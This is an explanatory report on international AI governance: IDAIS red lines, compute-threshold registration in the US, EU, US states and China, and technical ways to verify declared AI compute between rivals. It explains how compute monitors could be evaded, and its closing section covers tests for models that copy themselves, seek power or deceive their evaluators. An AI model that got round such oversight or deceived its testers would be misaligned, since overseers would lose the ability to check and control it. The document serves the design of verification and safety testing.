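Rivals may have been willing to sign only because the wording was vague. It is easier to agree that no system should "substantially" help someone design a weapon than to agree on how much help is substantial. The signatories came from competing countries, and some worked for companies that the rules would bind. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists the chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and ByteDance's head of research among the Beijing signatories, and a researcher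 from the American developer Anthropic among those in Venice and Shanghai. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* reported that Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who attended the Beijing meeting, found "remarkable agreement" on red lines.

Naming an institution would also have been awkward, because it could have looked like taking China's side or rejecting its proposal for one. The Shanghai participants called for an international body just before a conference in the same city, where China proposed a global AI cooperation organisation, tentatively based in Shanghai. There, Yao promoted the city as a potential global hub for AI safety governance, according to Yicai Global's *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*.

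Signatories can also agree on a phrase while disagreeing about what it implies. The Venice signatories called AI safety a "global public good" and argued that countries should cooperate on it separately from their wider competition. An essay from CISS describes the same phrase as China's position and connects it to the argument that a few nations should not monopolise the governance of AI risks. An American could easily sign a statement containing the phrase without accepting that argument.

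The English and Chinese versions of the statements also differ. In the English text on CHAI's website, developers "should" demonstrate to regulators' satisfaction that their systems will not cross red lines. In the Chinese text they must do so to obtain regulators' approval, which sounds more like a licensing system. The two versions of the London statement define non-state actors differently. The English version includes individuals, criminal groups and "other non-governmental entities", whereas the Chinese version on Tsinghua AIR's site defines them as actors without government authorisation. A private company hacking on a ministry's orders would seem to fit the English definition but not the Chinese one. These may be loose translations, but two governments could not leave such differences in a binding agreement.

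Still, compromise cannot explain all the gaps, because the participants were willing to sign demanding proposals. The executives from Zhipu and ByteDance endorsed mandatory registration and a spending target of a third of R&D. If rivals could agree on that, they could probably have agreed on a compute threshold too.

Most of the missing details are also ones nobody knew how to supply. In London the group could be specific about filtering training data because researchers already understood the method reasonably well. Thresholds for dangerous capabilities and ways for one state to check another needed more research, as the signatories acknowledged. In Beijing they called for methods to make the red lines operational before there was a meaningful risk of systems crossing them. In Venice they wrote that scientists still needed more consensus on what the red lines should be.

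The meetings leave little time for such work. In Beijing the participants discussed the risks and completed their statement on the first day, then presented it to senior Chinese officials and company executives on the second, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). They promised to extend the list of red lines at later dialogues, but the Venice statement only refers back to the list, and the London text does not mention it.

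The statements probably leave institutions unnamed because the scientists compromised, and lack most thresholds and methods of checking because the work is unfinished. More meetings of the same kind would not do much to supply those thresholds and methods, since three days of discussion cannot replace months of technical work. Registration should be the easiest proposal to complete, because counting the compute used in a training run requires much less new science than testing whether a system can deceive its regulators.

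## Registering training runs and reporting computing power

A US executive order on AI had already supplied most of the details missing from the IDAIS registration proposal. President Biden signed it on 30 October 2023, the day before the Oxford statement came out. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from developers and specified how much compute would trigger them (Federal Register, 2023).

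### What a developer declares

A registration scheme needs a compute threshold above which a developer must declare a model. Biden set it at $10^{26}$ operations, and a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, presumably because a much smaller model could be dangerous if it specialised in biology.

Under the order, a company would report its training plans in advance, along with its precautions against spies and hackers. It would also report who held the finished model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) and how those holders protected the weights. Finally, it would report the results of its tests of whether the model had dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or copying itself.

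Owners of large computing clusters, which are groups of networked machines, would report separately. The order covered clusters in a single data centre with a capacity of at least $10^{20}$ operations per second. Owners would declare each cluster's location and total computing power. Officials could then compare the two sets of reports and ask about a huge cluster on which nobody had declared any training.

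In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that companies report every quarter on their plans for the next six months and then answer the department's questions, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*. Companies with nothing to report would sometimes have to confirm that too, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Where this is required, a company hiding a training run would have to sign a false statement and could not just stay silent and later claim it had misunderstood the rules.

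The order's reporting rules gave officials information but no power to stop a training run. Registration in the European Union has more consequences. Under *Article 51, EU AI Act*, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. The notice may be due before training ends, according to a recital to the Act reproduced by Mishcon de Reya. The developer may argue that its model is an exception. If the Commission disagrees, it classifies the model as posing systemic risk, which brings further duties on testing, security and incident reporting. The Commission can also classify a model that nobody reported, and it publishes a list of classified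 models that omits trade secrets.

### Estimating the compute

The standard estimate for a training run is

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

where *C* is the number of operations, *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. The model needs about two operations per parameter to process each token, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

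For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives

$$6 \times (4 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 3.6 \times 10^{25}$$

The developer would have to notify the European Commission, because the total is 3.6 times the EU threshold. It would not have had to report the model under Biden's order, because the total is about a third of the US threshold of $10^{26}$ operations. Reaching that threshold with the same number of parameters would take about 42 trillion tokens.

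In the formula, *N* should include only the parameters a model uses for each token, which in many recent models is only some of them. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The correct estimate is about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, a third of the EU threshold. Counting every parameter would give $6 \times 10^{25}$, six times the threshold.

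An official could also estimate compute from the hardware. A cluster at Biden's reporting threshold, running at 40% of its maximum speed, would perform $10^{26}$ operations in about 29 days. If a developer declared far fewer operations than its cluster could have performed in the time, the official would have reason to ask what else the machines were doing.

### Whether officials needed the scientists

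Registration is a poor example of an idea that officials could not have raised themselves. Biden had already signed his order when the Oxford statement appeared, so the statement cannot have prompted it. The order was also more precise, and IDAIS participants did not propose compute thresholds until the Beijing statement, more than four months later. If there was any influence, the order more likely influenced the scientists than the other way around. Individual participants may have recommended registration to officials earlier, but they would have done so through their other work, not the dialogue.

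American officials had not proposed a register that they would share with China. The order directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to identify foreign customers who trained large models on their computers. In his message to Congress, *House Document 118-75*, Biden justified this as a response to malicious cyber activity. The United States would have had records of Chinese companies that trained such models on rented American chips, but China would have received nothing in return.

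An American official would have found it much more awkward to propose a reciprocal register. The dialogue may have added something here, because the Chinese scientists and executives who signed the Beijing statement showed that some influential people in China accepted domestic registration. But their signatures were little help in predicting whether the Chinese government would let Americans see the declarations.

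### The rules at the end of 2026

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). AGORA lists the Commerce Department's proposed rule as not finalised.

Trump signed a voluntary replacement in June 2026. It asks developers to give the government 30 days to examine an advanced model before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order explicitly rules out requiring a licence or prior approval, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). An earlier draft would have asked for up to 90 days. The White House pulled it after Trump reportedly worried that it would hold back American companies competing with Chinese ones, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight*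 (2026). Competition with China is a reason to want a shared register, but here it seems to have weakened the American rules.

Under Trump's order, whether the review covers a model depends on a classified test of its hacking ability. The test is closer to officials' concerns than a count of computing operations. But it cannot trigger a declaration before training, and the United States and China would find it hard to agree on it as a common threshold while it remains secret.

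The federal government can block a model, but without a register it has no routine way of finding out that someone is training one. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, describes the use of export controls to decide which models the public can have as a "de-facto licensing regime".

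Several states have kept the computing-power threshold set under Biden. California's law, which took effect in January 2026, relies mainly on published safety documents and incident reports. New York adopted California's definition of a covered model, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, and added a filing requirement that starts on 1 January 2027. A similar requirement starts in Illinois the same day. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws together as a de facto national standard.

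The new filings register companies, not training runs. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a large developer to file its names, addresses, main owners and contact details, and to renew the filing every two years. The developer cannot legally develop or operate an advanced model in the state without this filing. The listed contents do not include a training run's start date, size or data centre. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires much the same information every year. Both states will also receive regular summaries of any assessments developers make of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, so they may learn about some models before release.

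A bipartisan group in Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. The bill would create a federal register of large developers and let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. It would also stop states from imposing similar rules. As of September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no action since the bill was referred to committee.

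China also requires filings, but the requirement depends on how a company uses its model. Under measures in force since August 2023, providers of public generative AI services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms. The measures do not cover research models that the public cannot use, and they do not appear to set a compute threshold. MacCarthy thinks China could easily adapt its existing review of AI content to restrict models on safety grounds.

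| Jurisdiction | Compute threshold | What the government receives | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | $10^{25}$ operations | Notice of each model within two weeks | In force |
| US federal government | None | Voluntary early access to models | In force |
| California | $10^{26}$ | Incident reports and risk summaries | In force |
| New York | $10^{26}$, and revenue above $500 million for filing | Company details every two years | Starts 1 January 2027 |
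| Illinois | $10^{26}$, and revenue above $500 million for filing | Company details every year; audit reports from 2028 | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | $10^{26}$, plus revenue and spending thresholds for registration | Company registration, audits and incident reports | Bill in committee |
| China | None known | Security assessments and algorithm filings for public services | In force |

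Of these governments, only the European Union clearly requires developers to declare individual models because of the compute used to train them.

### Sharing declarations with a rival

If the United States and China each kept a register like the one Biden ordered and exchanged the entries, each would receive information valuable to an intelligence service: the locations of the other's largest clusters, its companies' training plans, and a description of how those companies guard their model weights.

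Even a short declaration could reveal roughly when a finished model will be available to steal. If an American developer declared a training run of $2 \times 10^{26}$ operations on a cluster with a capacity of $10^{20}$ operations per second, Chinese officials could assume the cluster would run at 40% of capacity and calculate that training would take about 58 days. With the start date, they could then estimate when it would finish.

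The governments could exchange less information. Each might report only how many runs exceeded a threshold in the previous quarter, without names, places or exact sizes. This would protect companies better but make false declarations harder to catch, because they would contain so little to check. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, accept the risk that their plan could leak sensitive information. They want the United States and China to lead a ban on training runs above $10^{24}$ operations, with approval and monitoring for those between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$. Under a ban, each side has more reason to cheat, so each needs to see more of what the other is doing.

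Companies might also tell their own government less if they expected it to pass the information to a rival. The voluntary American scheme involves no exchange with China, but the Congressional Research Service warns that sensitive details about models in federal systems could still attract malicious actors.

Another option is mutual recognition, in which each country accepts a declaration made under the other's rules. In a domestic example, Illinois officials can designate federal rules that are at least as strict as the state's own. A developer that follows those federal rules then satisfies the state law, and breaking them also violates the state law.

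Recognising each other's filings would be difficult even for friendly governments, because their thresholds differ. The 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example crosses the EU threshold but not the one in the American state laws, so Europeans relying on American filings would not learn of it. Recognition between the United States and China would be harder still, because China's filing requirement depends on whether a developer offers a public service, not on the size of the training run. The New York and Illinois laws also cover only individuals and nongovernmental organisations, so their registers would omit a military laboratory's training run, even though a rival might worry about that run most.

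MacCarthy proposes certifying models instead, to avoid some of these problems. A neutral technical body would set safety standards, authorised auditors would test models from every country, and American hosting services would accept foreign open models only if they had passed. Chinese developers would have a reason to cooperate and would not have to reveal their training plans. But certification would work only for models that someone wanted to distribute, so it would not help a government find out about a secret project.

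### Objections to compute thresholds

The most common objection is that compute is a poor measure of danger because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less of it. If the compute required halved every year (a hypothetical rate), a model that needed $10^{26}$ operations in 2023 would need only $1.25 \times 10^{25}$ in 2026, far below the American threshold. Scher and colleagues estimate that two models near the frontier in late 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ and $5 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train, which is below even the EU threshold.

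Defenders of thresholds can reply that registration is only a first filter. Declaring a harmless model takes a developer little effort, and the EU lets the developer argue for an exemption afterwards. Missing a dangerous model is a bigger problem than registering a harmless one. The Commission can classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, but it may not learn about the model until its release. Compute thresholds therefore work best for the largest projects, and less well for a competitor who copies their methods cheaply a year later.

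Governments could lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient. The EU Act requires the Commission to amend its threshold when necessary to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. Biden's order also required the Commerce Department to update its thresholds regularly. Yet the same $10^{26}$ appears in the state laws of 2026, and McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* traces the Illinois figure to the revoked order. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could raise the threshold by regulation, but the summary mentions no power to lower it. Raising it would keep ordinary models out of the register as compute gets cheaper, but would not address small models becoming more capable.

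An international threshold would be harder to update, because every change could reopen the bargaining. Scher and colleagues would limit how many countries must consent, starting with the United States and China. They say nobody knows how much training would produce particularly dangerous abilities, so they set their thresholds low. Their lower threshold is a ten-thousandth of the American states' figure, so two governments could agree to register "large" training runs and still be far from agreeing on which runs count as large.

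Developers also use a growing amount of compute after pretraining, the initial run on a huge body of data. They might use it for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. New York and Illinois count this compute too, so a developer that used $8 \times 10^{25}$ operations for pretraining and $3 \times 10^{25}$ for reinforcement learning would cross their threshold. But New York's definition covers only developers that use that much compute themselves. A company that downloaded someone else's model and cheaply retrained it to remove its safeguards would seem to fall outside the law, whereas the Oxford signatories wanted governments to register such modified models.

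A more serious gap is that training thresholds don't count the compute used when people run a model. A model can often solve harder problems by generating a long chain of reasoning before it answers. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) use pretraining compute as a proxy for danger but acknowledge that agreements may later need to cover post-training and use.

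Cluster reports would help with this, because running a model on a large scale also takes a lot of chips. Biden's order would have made owners report any big cluster, whatever they used it for. The American state laws kept his threshold for models but dropped the cluster reports, though the reports may have been the more durable part of the order. But the order counted only machines in a single data centre. Scher and Thiergart warn that developers could spread one large training run across many smaller sites, with perhaps 5,000 chips in each, so governments might have to monitor fairly small data centres too.

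## Checking declared computing power in chips and data centres

Suppose a Chinese developer declared a 400-billion-parameter model like the one in the earlier example, trained with $3.6 \times 10^{25}$ operations, and American officials wanted to check the figure. A chip such as Nvidia's H100 performs about $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations per second during training, so the run would take

$$\frac{3.6 \times 10^{25}}{4 \times 10^{14}} = 9 \times 10^{10}\ \text{chip-seconds}$$

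or 25 million chip-hours. That would keep 10,000 chips busy for about 104 days. Real projects reach this size. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, cite Meta's record of 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s for its Llama 3 models, which comes to about 21 million chip-hours.

The officials would want to know whether the declared chips did the declared work, and whether China had undeclared chips. A developer's own report cannot settle either question, and the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that self-reporting doesn't replace outside checks. Both countries would also have to want verification. An article in War on the Rocks considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and allow monitoring. The article assumes that neither country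 expects a short lead to bring a lasting monopoly, since a country that did would prefer to hide its progress.

### Counting and locating chips

To count chips, inspectors need production and sales records and a declaration of where the chips are now. The count shows how much computing power a country has, but not what it is using the chips for. It also reveals where the data centres are, as an exchange of cluster reports does. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start immediately, with inspectors counting the chips in each building and installing cameras to check that none are removed.

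New chips are easier to follow because so few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study from the Existential Risk Observatory, notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they use. Inspectors could track each chip from the factory to its data centre.

Older chips are the main obstacle to checking declarations. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the others but might still leave about a million unaccounted for. A million chips working together could finish the example run in 25 hours. This is close to a worst case, because a secret owner probably wouldn't have them all in one place and an agreement would produce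 declarations that Epoch AI did not have.

Satellites can find the largest undeclared sites. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. In one test, an image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Smaller sites are harder to identify because the cooling equipment for 1,000 chips resembles that of a hotel or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

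The example run is therefore at the limit of what satellites can reliably find, even if nobody tries to hide it. If somebody does, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Lower limits on training would make the search harder. Scher and colleagues would ban training above $10^{24}$ operations, a threshold that 1,000 chips could reach in 29 days.

Chips could also report their own locations, which might help with export controls too. Servers at known places would send a chip a signal and time its reply. A fast reply would show the chip was nearby, because no signal travels faster than light. This would reveal only a rough location and wouldn't require inspectors to enter the building. But each chip would identify itself with a secret digital key, and anyone who extracted the key could answer from somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart expect chips to need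 better protection against tampering first.

### Inspecting data centres

Inspectors on site can compare the chips with the declaration, examine the cabling, watch who goes in and out, and confirm that machines are switched off. Scher and colleagues would have inspectors continuously check how data centres use their chips, and would require owners to turn off any chips that could not be checked well enough with the available methods. Koopmanschap and Barten regard a complete shutdown as the last resort that still works if every other method fails. It is very expensive, because the same chips may be serving millions of paying customers.

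The technology for inspections exists. The main weakness of inspections is that a server training a banned model looks much like one answering customers' questions. An on-site inspector would need to see the code to tell them apart, which could expose the company's most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for technical methods that aren't ready. But they assume strong political will, and access is probably what the US and Chinese governments would be least willing to give.

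Inspectors can also learn from staff through whistleblower programmes and interviews. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists these among the methods closest to ready, because they need no new technology. Nobody knows how well they would work, since that depends on how many employees know about a violation and how loyal they are. Intelligence agencies can investigate without the other country's permission, but outsiders have trouble confirming the agencies' findings.

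### Recording work and running samples again

A more precise method is to have the operator log everything its chips do, and then repeat some of the work to check the log. Cloud companies already keep the simplest logs, because they record usage to bill for it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes audits that would calculate how much computing power each customer used from the number of chips, their speed, how fully the customer used them and for how long. The companies would have to share information, since a customer could divide a large project among several of them.

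An operator working with a rival government would need to prove that the log was accurate without handing it over. For each record, it would give the inspectors a hash, a short code computed from the data. Nobody can work back from the hash to the data, but if the operator later altered the record, the hash would no longer match. The inspectors would pick some hashes at random, and the operator would load the original data for those jobs into a secure cluster that both countries trusted. The cluster would repeat the work and report only whether the results matched.

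If a fraction $p$ of the records is false and the inspectors check $k$ of them, their chance of finding at least one false record is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks would give a 96% chance of catching an operator that had falsified one record in a thousand. The number of checks doesn't grow with the size of the data centre, so sampling takes much less work than repeating everything.

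Sampling finds false records, but not work that the operator left out of the log. To find unlogged work, inspectors need to account for the chips' time. A site with 12,000 chips has about 30 million chip-hours available in 104 days. If inspectors confirmed that the site used 27 million of these to answer customers, the remaining 3 million would be enough for about $4.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations. That would rule out a secret run above the EU threshold of $10^{25}$, but not one above the $10^{24}$ limit. To rule out a run above $10^{24}$, inspectors would have to account for nearly 98% of the available chip-hours.

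The biggest missing piece is the trusted cluster. Whoever controlled it could steal a model or fake a result, so both countries would have to inspect its hardware and guard the building. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, July 2025) proposes a "mutually verified data center" for this purpose. Rerunning the same work also doesn't always give exactly the same result, because chips can round numbers differently. Inspectors would have to tolerate small differences, which leaves a dishonest operator a little room to cheat.

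Cryptography might eventually replace the cluster. An article in Lawfare explains that one country can run an agreed program on its private data and prove to another that the result is correct, without showing the data. Dong Ting, the Tsinghua fellow who took part in the dialogue with Brookings, favours this approach, writing in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that modern cryptography can already prove that something happened while revealing nothing about a model's weights or data. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), keeps such proofs as a backup until they mature. These views are compatible if the proofs work for small computations but remain too slow for the enormous ones inside a data centre.

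### Monitoring network traffic

A developer that trains a model in secret will usually want to get it out of the data centre. Cankaya and colleagues therefore propose putting a monitoring device called a network tap on every data link into or out of the building. The taps would compute hashes of all the traffic and send them to the inspectors, while the operator kept the traffic itself. The inspectors could later demand the data behind particular hashes and check, in a secure facility, that declared work had produced it.

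The designers tried to avoid any chip that both countries would have to trust. An optical splitter, which divides a beam of light in two, gives the operator a copy of everything the tap sends to the inspectors, so the operator can make sure that only hashes leave. The device also needs random numbers, which a dishonest party could use to carry a hidden message. To prevent this, each country commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two numbers.

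An operator could still leak information by hiding it in the slight variations in a model's answers. The designers estimate that, in the worst case, a site with 200,000 chips could leak about 40 million bits per second this way, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Making the model's answers exactly reproducible would prevent most of this leakage. The tap also wouldn't detect secret training whose results stayed inside the building, so inspectors might need more taps between the chips.

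Nobody has yet tested the full design in hardware. The designers expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months, plus a modest amount for parts.

Governments could also restrict traffic instead of recording it. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Text answers would fit through the slow connections, but the much larger updates that chips exchange during a big training run would not. This needs only small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors never see any code. But it would also block large training runs that developers declare honestly, so it suits a ban on such runs much better than a register of them.

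### Measuring electricity

The best recent test results come from electrical sensors. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. The detection software was trained only on permitted work, which meant answering users or sitting idle, and flagged anything else. On the test day, Kimpson hid short bursts of training among the permitted work. The software detected all 188 bursts that counted, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

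*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Kimpson's monitor avoids this problem because the operator has to declare every kind of work in advance and the inspectors investigate everything else. It also did better than some earlier detectors against disguised training. Kimpson cites two other tests from 2026 in which software recognised training with 97% and 98% accuracy, but detection rates fell sharply, in one case to 43%, against some disguises that the software had not seen before.

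The experiment used only one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, less than a two-thousandth of the number in the example run. A commercial data centre runs many models under changing loads, and inspectors would need recordings of every permitted kind of work. If an operator secretly trained a model during those recordings, the monitor could learn to treat training as normal and would then fail to flag it. Inspectors would have to witness the recordings and later test the monitor with forbidden work.

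False alarms could also become a serious problem. If each of 10,000 chips had its own sensor and the same rate of false alarms, inspectors would receive more than 1,100 an hour, though that rate is based on a single alarm, which is far too few to establish it. A large hidden run would set off thousands of sensors together, so inspectors could ignore many isolated alarms, but they would need to agree on a rule for this beforehand. Cankaya's working paper warns that an agreement would collapse if inspectors treated every technical fault as cheating, and would deter nobody if operators could explain away every real violation as a fault.

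A single power meter for the whole building would be simpler. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, model how the repeated steps of a training run create a regular pattern in power use. In simulated data, their method detected training hidden among declared work, and it would reveal very little about the model being trained. It has not yet been tested on a real data centre with an uncooperative owner.

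### Features on the chips

Chips could record their own work, which would make separate sensors less important. Some already have security features that restrict them to approved software or hide data from the machine's owner. Baker and colleagues think such features could eventually give inspectors the most detailed view of what chips are doing. With good encryption, the other side would learn only the agreed facts, such as the size of a training run.

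A government that relied on a chip to report computing power would have to trust the chip. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of ways to check chip design and manufacturing, which found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Nobody can patch a flaw built into the silicon. Beijing would have good reason to doubt an American-designed chip that reported on Chinese companies, and Washington would be just as suspicious of a Chinese one. Owners might also have to replace existing chips that were not secure enough.

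A separate security processor attached to each chip could be quicker. It might copy parts of the chip's memory to compare with the declared work, and sit in an enclosure that would destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips. Their estimate is much more definite than the Venice signatories' "eventually", but the device still has to be built and tested.

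### How the main studies compare

Four studies look at these methods together. None finds the full set of technical tools ready for use between rivals, but they differ on what governments could do in the meantime.

| Study | Possible now | Main work remaining | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart (November 2024, released more widely in 2025) | Counting chips, inspections, interviews | Trusted clusters, secure chips, methods that resist cheating | Years for most methods; under two for one add-on processor |
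| Baker and colleagues (July 2025) | Whistleblower programmes, interviews, intelligence | Chip features, network taps, sensors | "Eventually", if research succeeds |
| Harack and colleagues (July 2025) | Joint projects and some sharing agreements, but not rules on data-centre computing | Verification hardware and a mutually verified data centre | A few years of serious effort |
| Koopmanschap and Barten (July 2026) | Tracking new chips, finding large sites, shutting down monitored ones | Finding smaller or deliberately hidden sites | No estimate |

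The Oxford report rates rules on data-centre computing as unverifiable today, whereas Scher and Thiergart write that countries could probably verify many agreements even if they had to do so very soon. Much of the difference arises because Harack and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that the checks must protect those secrets, while Scher and Thiergart allow governments to make up for missing technology with more intrusive inspections. Both could be right, in which case a US-China agreement reached now would need either unusual openness or a lot of idle chips.

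*How to Catch a GPU* shifts the focus from what known chips are doing to whether inspectors know about every chip. This is a useful correction because even a perfect sensor in a declared building gives no information about an undeclared one. But the study's assessment of declared buildings is optimistic because it counts shutdown as a solution, and it doesn't examine how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. Two countries that want to keep their data centres running still need to verify their use by re-running work and monitoring traffic.

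Cost estimates are less developed. Cankaya's working paper sets a target cost of less than 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, ideally less than 1%. For 10,000 chips at an assumed $30,000 each, that means less than $30 million, ideally less than $3 million. These figures are targets for what governments and companies might accept, not supplier quotes.

Engineers have begun to build pilots. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* says the company, which also hosted the chip that Kimpson used, is assembling a system to re-run work on a rack of H200s with network taps. Another company, Lucid Computing, has put monitoring equipment on racks of H100 servers. A government-funded team of testers controls the test plan for Lucid's project and publishes both failures and successes. Amodo's article gives no results for either project. Most of these methods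 still lack tests in which independent teams try to cheat them.

### The joint paper of November 2026

The four studies come from teams based mainly in the United States and Europe. On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum, which convenes IDAIS, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by twelve Chinese and Western authors. It begins with lessons from past cooperation, then discusses how to turn general goals for AI governance into "concrete, checkable claims" and considers three complementary approaches to checking them.

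The joint paper divides verification into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches. These names fit the existing methods fairly well. Oversight presumably relies on people, such as inspectors and auditors. Proof would cover evidence that a computation took place as declared, including cryptographic proofs and perhaps repeating the computation. Infrastructure would include equipment in chips, networks and data centres. Baker and colleagues had already sorted six methods into those on the chip, those attached to it and those relying on personnel, so the joint paper's three categories are not a new technical discovery.

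Its emphasis on checkable claims may be more useful. Amodo's engineers say they need companies and governments to tell them which claims matter most, because some tools can check only one. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) describes one such choice. Inspectors could check that chips run only approved models, which would support a pause in training. Or they could check that training stays within agreed limits, which is arguably harder but lets some training continue. A register of training runs needs the second kind of check, so the two governments would have to decide what to verify before engineers could choose the equipment.

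The paper also discusses how the countries could research verification in a way both would trust. Western researchers had recommended such cooperation before. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) identified verification as a suitable subject, and Saad Siddiqui and Sören Mindermann worked on both papers. The joint paper is new in that Chinese scholars have put their names to a shared analysis of the problem. It would be hard to persuade Beijing to accept a method that only Americans had designed and tested, however good it was.

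According to the paper's abstract, the mechanisms vary in maturity, and finding practical, acceptable arrangements will take more research, testing and contact with public authorities and industry. Its stated aim is to support dialogue and mutual learning in preparation for more capable AI. The abstract does not name a particular mechanism for the two countries to pilot, so it provides a basis for choosing a proposal but does not make one.

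A first pilot could be small. Cankaya and colleagues say one server running a model, one network tap and one server for checking the results would be enough for a basic demonstration. If the United States and China used a model with public weights, neither would risk exposing a secret model. Engineers from each country could try to cheat the system and then publish which attempts succeeded.

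## Turning red lines on AI behaviour into tests a rival state can check

Someone has to test a model to learn whether it can copy itself or hack a bank, because even a complete record of what every chip in a data centre did would not show this. The IDAIS Beijing statement would require developers to demonstrate convincingly that their systems would not cross any of its five red lines. In practice, this usually means an evaluation, in which testers set a model tasks and score what it does. Each red line would need a task and a pass mark, and a rival government would need a reason to believe the score.

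### What each line asks a tester to measure

To measure an ability such as self-copying, hacking or deception, testers try hard to bring it out, using good tools and switching off the model's safeguards. One success shows that the ability exists, but repeated failures may only show that the testers weren't skilled enough.

A test for power seeking has to measure how a model behaves, because its ability to acquire more access when told to is weak evidence of whether it would do so on its own. Testers would have to give it an ordinary task with extra money or access within reach, then record how often it took more than the task required.

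The red line on weapons concerns how much a model helps people design them, so testing the model alone isn't enough. Testers could give one group of volunteers the model and another group only a search engine, and compare how far each gets. The tasks have to be harmless stand-ins, since volunteers can't be allowed to design a real pathogen, and experts will disagree about how well results on these tasks predict the ability to design a real weapon.

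| Red line | What it restricts | What a test could measure | What the signatories left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying or improving itself | Ability | Working copies per attempt; AI research done without human decisions | How much human help puts a system outside the line |
| Seeking power | Conduct | How often a model takes money, accounts or access it doesn't need | What is "undue" |
| Helping to design weapons | Effect on people | Difference in results between groups with and without the model | How much help is "substantial" |
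| Cyberattack | Ability | Attacks completed without help, and the damage they could do | How large a loss is "serious" |
| Deception | Ability | How often testers misjudge a model that has reason to mislead them | How often is "consistently" |

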